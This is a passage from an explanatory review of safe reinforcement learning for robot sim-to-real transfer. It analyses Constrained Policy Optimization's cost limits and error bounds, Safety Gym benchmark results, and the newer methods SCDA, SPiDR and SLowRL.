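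In CPO, each safety rule has its own cost function C, separate from the reward, and its own limit d. The limit applies to J_C, the expected sum of costs over time, discounted in the same way as rewards. For the cup, the cost could be 1 for each timestep past the tilt limit and 0 otherwise. With Held and colleagues' discount factor, γ = 0.95, a cup that is always tipped would have J_C = 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. A limit of d = 2 would then let the cup be tipped about a tenth of the time.

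A limit is easier to choose than a penalty weight. In one simulated task in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, a four-legged robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe zone. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot spent far too long outside the zone, and with a weight of 5 it never learned to earn any reward. The torque method's experiments also used a fixed penalty weight, so they depended on a similar choice.

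Each CPO update starts from the current policy π_k and solves this problem for the new policy π:

maximise E[ A(s,a) ]

subject to J_C(π_k) + E[ A_C(s,a) ] / (1 − γ) ≤ d

and E[ D_KL(π‖π_k) ] ≤ δ

The states come from the old policy's rollouts and the actions from the new policy. Without the cost constraint, this would be a TRPO update. A_C is the *cost advantage*, the expected future cost after an action minus the old policy's average future cost from the same state. Adding the average cost advantage to the old policy's measured cost gives a local estimate of the new policy's cost.

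Because A_C includes later costs, it also counts the delayed spills that the torque method's predictions miss.

CPO only makes violations rarer. Unless the designer includes force in the cost function, a spill at 30 N·m counts the same as one at 0.5 N·m. A torque limit makes each violation less harmful, which matters most in the first batch after transfer. CPO has to run the simulated policy on the real robot before it can measure the cost, whereas a low torque limit already protects the robot at the first timestep.

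CPO applies more widely than the torque method because it works with any cost that depends on states and actions and doesn't assume that damage grows with torque. Held and his co-authors rightly called the torque method's assumptions restrictive. But the CPO paper tested its method only in simulation, where a point mass, a four-legged robot and a humanoid moved in circles or collected apples while avoiding bombs. The torque method had run on a real arm, though on only one task.

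A designer could combine the two methods by replacing TRPO with CPO in the torque method's loop. CPO has the same kind of KL cap as TRPO, so the allowance for policy changes, Δ2, would stay the same.

### How errors build up

CPO's cost estimate is only local, so the new policy may exceed the limit. The paper proves a bound on how far:

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

- d is the cost limit.
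- √(2δ) reflects how much the actions can change under the KL cap.
- ε is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, if the new policy picks one action and the old policy picks the rest.
- 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of timesteps that matter, here 20. It appears twice because costs add up over time and so do the differences in the states that the robot visits. The extra γ is there because an action can change the state only from the next timestep on.

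The squared term points to the main theoretical gap in the torque method. Held and colleagues reuse the states from the last batch, even though changing the torque affects the arm's position at every later timestep.

Suppose a policy never tips the cup, and an update then changes 12.6% of its actions, which is what the method allows for when δ = 0.05. In the worst case, every changed action tips the cup and the arm never rights it. The chance of at least one changed action in ten timesteps, or half a second, is 1 − 0.874¹⁰, or about 74%. The cup would be tipped for about 97% of a ten-second episode, while Δ2 allows for a rise of only 12.6 percentage points. At a torque limit of 3 N·m, the expected damage would be 2.9, almost six times a D_safe of 0.5.

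Real updates should do much less harm, because most changed torques are harmless and the arm can often recover. If one changed action in a hundred tipped the cup for good, the cup would be tipped about 12% of the time, just within the allowance. If two in a hundred did, the cup would be tipped about 22% of the time. So the prediction holds only if changed actions rarely have lasting effects, and the method cannot check this in advance.

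A rigorous correction would make the method nearly useless. The analysis behind CPO implies that the share of discounted time spent in different states can be up to γ/(1 − γ) times the share of changed actions. Here that bound is 19 × 0.126 = 2.4. Since a share can't exceed 1, the correction would have to allow for the possibility that every timestep might be unsafe, and the method could never raise the torque limit above D_safe. Getting the allowance back down to 0.126 would require a δ about 360 times smaller, which would make learning very slow.

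CPO's own bound has the same weakness. With γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, the possible overshoot is about 120ε, though the total cost can't exceed 20 even if the cup is always tipped. With d = 2, the bound exceeds that maximum once ε is above 0.15, so it no longer limits the cost. ε can get that high if, in just one state, the new policy's next action raises the chance of tipping the cup for good by one percentage point.

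*Constrained Policy Optimization* also describes an update that provably keeps the cost within its limit, as long as the starting policy does. The update penalizes any change in the policy and leaves a matching margin below the cost limit. Achiam, Held and their co-authors didn't use this update because its steps would be too small in practice.

The version they ran is an approximation that treats reward and cost as linear in the network's parameters, then shrinks the step until the estimated cost is acceptable. If no allowed step can meet the limit, it takes a step meant only to lower the cost. For extra margin, a learned model predicts the chance of entering an unsafe state soon, and the algorithm adds this chance to the cost.

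### CPO's later record

The main alternative to CPO is a *Lagrangian* method, which subtracts a penalty from the reward. During training, it raises the penalty's weight while the cost is above the limit and lowers it while the cost is below. In the 2017 experiments, a Lagrangian method usually met the limit by the end of training but sometimes exceeded it earlier, for instance when the four-legged robot learned to run, whereas CPO stayed close to the limit throughout.

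Two years later, Achiam helped to overturn that result in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, written with Ray and Amodei. The paper introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes among hazards. The layout changes in every episode, so a robot can't memorise a safe route. The three researchers trained each algorithm on 18 tasks, with three random seeds per task and a limit of 25 unsafe timesteps per 1,000-step episode. The table gives average results as a fraction of those for unconstrained Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO).

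| Algorithm | Return | Cost above the limit | Cost rate over all of training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO, no constraint | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| PPO, Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO, Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

CPO removed less than half of the excess cost, while the Lagrangian methods removed nearly all of it. Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's result to its approximation errors and infer that these tasks are harder than the earlier ones.

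The Lagrangian methods were safer but had much lower returns. On the tasks with a four-legged robot, their returns were close to zero, so they may have been safe partly because the robot did very little. CPO also did badly on these tasks, with slightly more excess cost than unconstrained PPO.

The comparison also left out CPO's learned model of upcoming danger. In the 2017 tests, that model corrected for almost all of CPO's approximation errors, but CPO came close to staying within its limits even without the model. Leaving it out may therefore explain part of the poor result, but probably not all of it.

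Achiam's 2021 doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describes Safety Gym as the work that revealed CPO's limits and prompted a change of direction. The next step was a Lagrangian method that borrows from control engineering. An ordinary Lagrangian penalty depends on accumulated excess cost, so it reacts late and can oscillate. The new method also responds to the current excess, which damps the oscillations, and to how fast the cost is rising, which can prevent an overshoot.

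CPO did better in Tetteh and Fleming's 2026 navigation tests, so its ranking evidently depends on the tasks and the implementation. All of these tests also differ considerably from running a policy on a real robot. Achiam calls Safety Gym's hazards crude representations of those in robotics and says the benchmark can't show whether a system is safe to deploy.

Ray and colleagues observe that standard algorithms that learn only from fresh experience, without a model of the world, have to keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. Both CPO and the torque method learn this way. The observation supports the idea behind the torque limit, because if some violations are unavoidable, it makes sense to limit the harm each one can do.

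### Safe transfer since 2025

Three recent methods, SCDA, SPiDR and SLowRL, approach the transfer problem in other ways and don't appear to be based on the torque method. The SCDA and SPiDR papers cite CPO but not Held's transfer paper, and the SLowRL paper cites neither.

**SCDA** keeps training the policy on the real robot. In *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained a KUKA arm in simulations with varied physics, then continued training on the real arm with a tenth of the cost limit. The update lowers cost when it is clearly above the limit, raises reward when cost is clearly below it, and balances the two in between. A further penalty limits changes to the network parameters that mattered most in simulation, so the arm keeps its general skill.

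In the grasping task, the arm practised on one object position for 100 episodes, each lasting up to 20 seconds or until a collision. Grasp success rose from 20% to 60% on the real arm and from 20% to 40% in a realistic simulation. These results come from only five seeds, and all are multiples of 20%, as they would be with a single test per seed. A separate reaching task gives clearer evidence for the cost limit, because versions trained only to maximize reward learned to move faster, overshot the target and hit the joint limits.

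*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the danger of learning in the real world by training the policy entirely in simulation. It runs several simulators with different physical parameters side by side and compares their predictions of the next state. Where the predictions differ, the algorithm adds to the cost, so the policy learns to avoid situations that the simulators can't predict well.

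SPiDR met its cost limit on both real robots used to test it, a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1. Ordinary domain randomization met the limit in simulation but exceeded it on both real robots. The Go1 completed all its trials without falling when trained with SPiDR, but with RAMU, another method for robust safe learning, it followed its commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest. RAMU, however, had trained without varied physics. Even setting the cost limit to zero in simulation didn't make an ordinary policy safe enough on the real race car.

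SPiDR still needs some real-world runs to choose the weight on disagreement, which As and colleagues start large and lower until the real cost approaches the limit. Like the torque method, this procedure starts cautiously and becomes less cautious as evidence accumulates, but a person makes the adjustment and the policy doesn't learn on the robot.

**SLowRL** (Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues, 2026) freezes the simulated policy and uses real-world training to learn a small correction to each layer of the network. Each correction is the product of one column and one row of numbers, so a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs needs 512 new numbers instead of 65,536. If the robot tilts too far, a separate recovery policy takes over and returns it to a stable stance.

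The paper's table gives the average number of falls and other failures during training, over four seeds:

| Method | Trotting | Jumping |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full retraining, no safety mechanism | 14.25 | 69.0 |
| Full retraining with recovery policy | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| SLowRL | 0.0 | 2.0 |

The text describes SLowRL's failure rate as zero, but the jumping figure contradicts this. The text also doesn't specify whether the counts come from the real robot or a simulator. The reported 46.5% reduction in training time is an average over two transfers from one simulator to another. The clearest hardware result is for jumping on a Unitree Go2, another four-legged robot. In 60 minutes of real-world training, SLowRL raised the average reward from −19 to −7, while full retraining with the recovery policy levelled off near −15.

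### Held's work after Berkeley

Held moved to Carnegie Mellon University in 2017, and a few of his later papers deal with safety. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (ICRA 2024) combines reinforcement learning with trajectory optimization, which plans a whole movement instead of one action at a time. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the usual mathematical model of states, actions and rewards.

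*Force Constrained Visual Policy* (2024) is about robots that help people get dressed. It constrains force, which is more directly related to injury than motor torque. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (CoRL 2025) applies red-teaming, the deliberate search for failures, to robots that handle objects.

Held's main focus has since shifted from safety to what his university page calls perceptual robot learning, which combines perception and planning so that robots can handle unfamiliar objects, including transparent ones and cloth.
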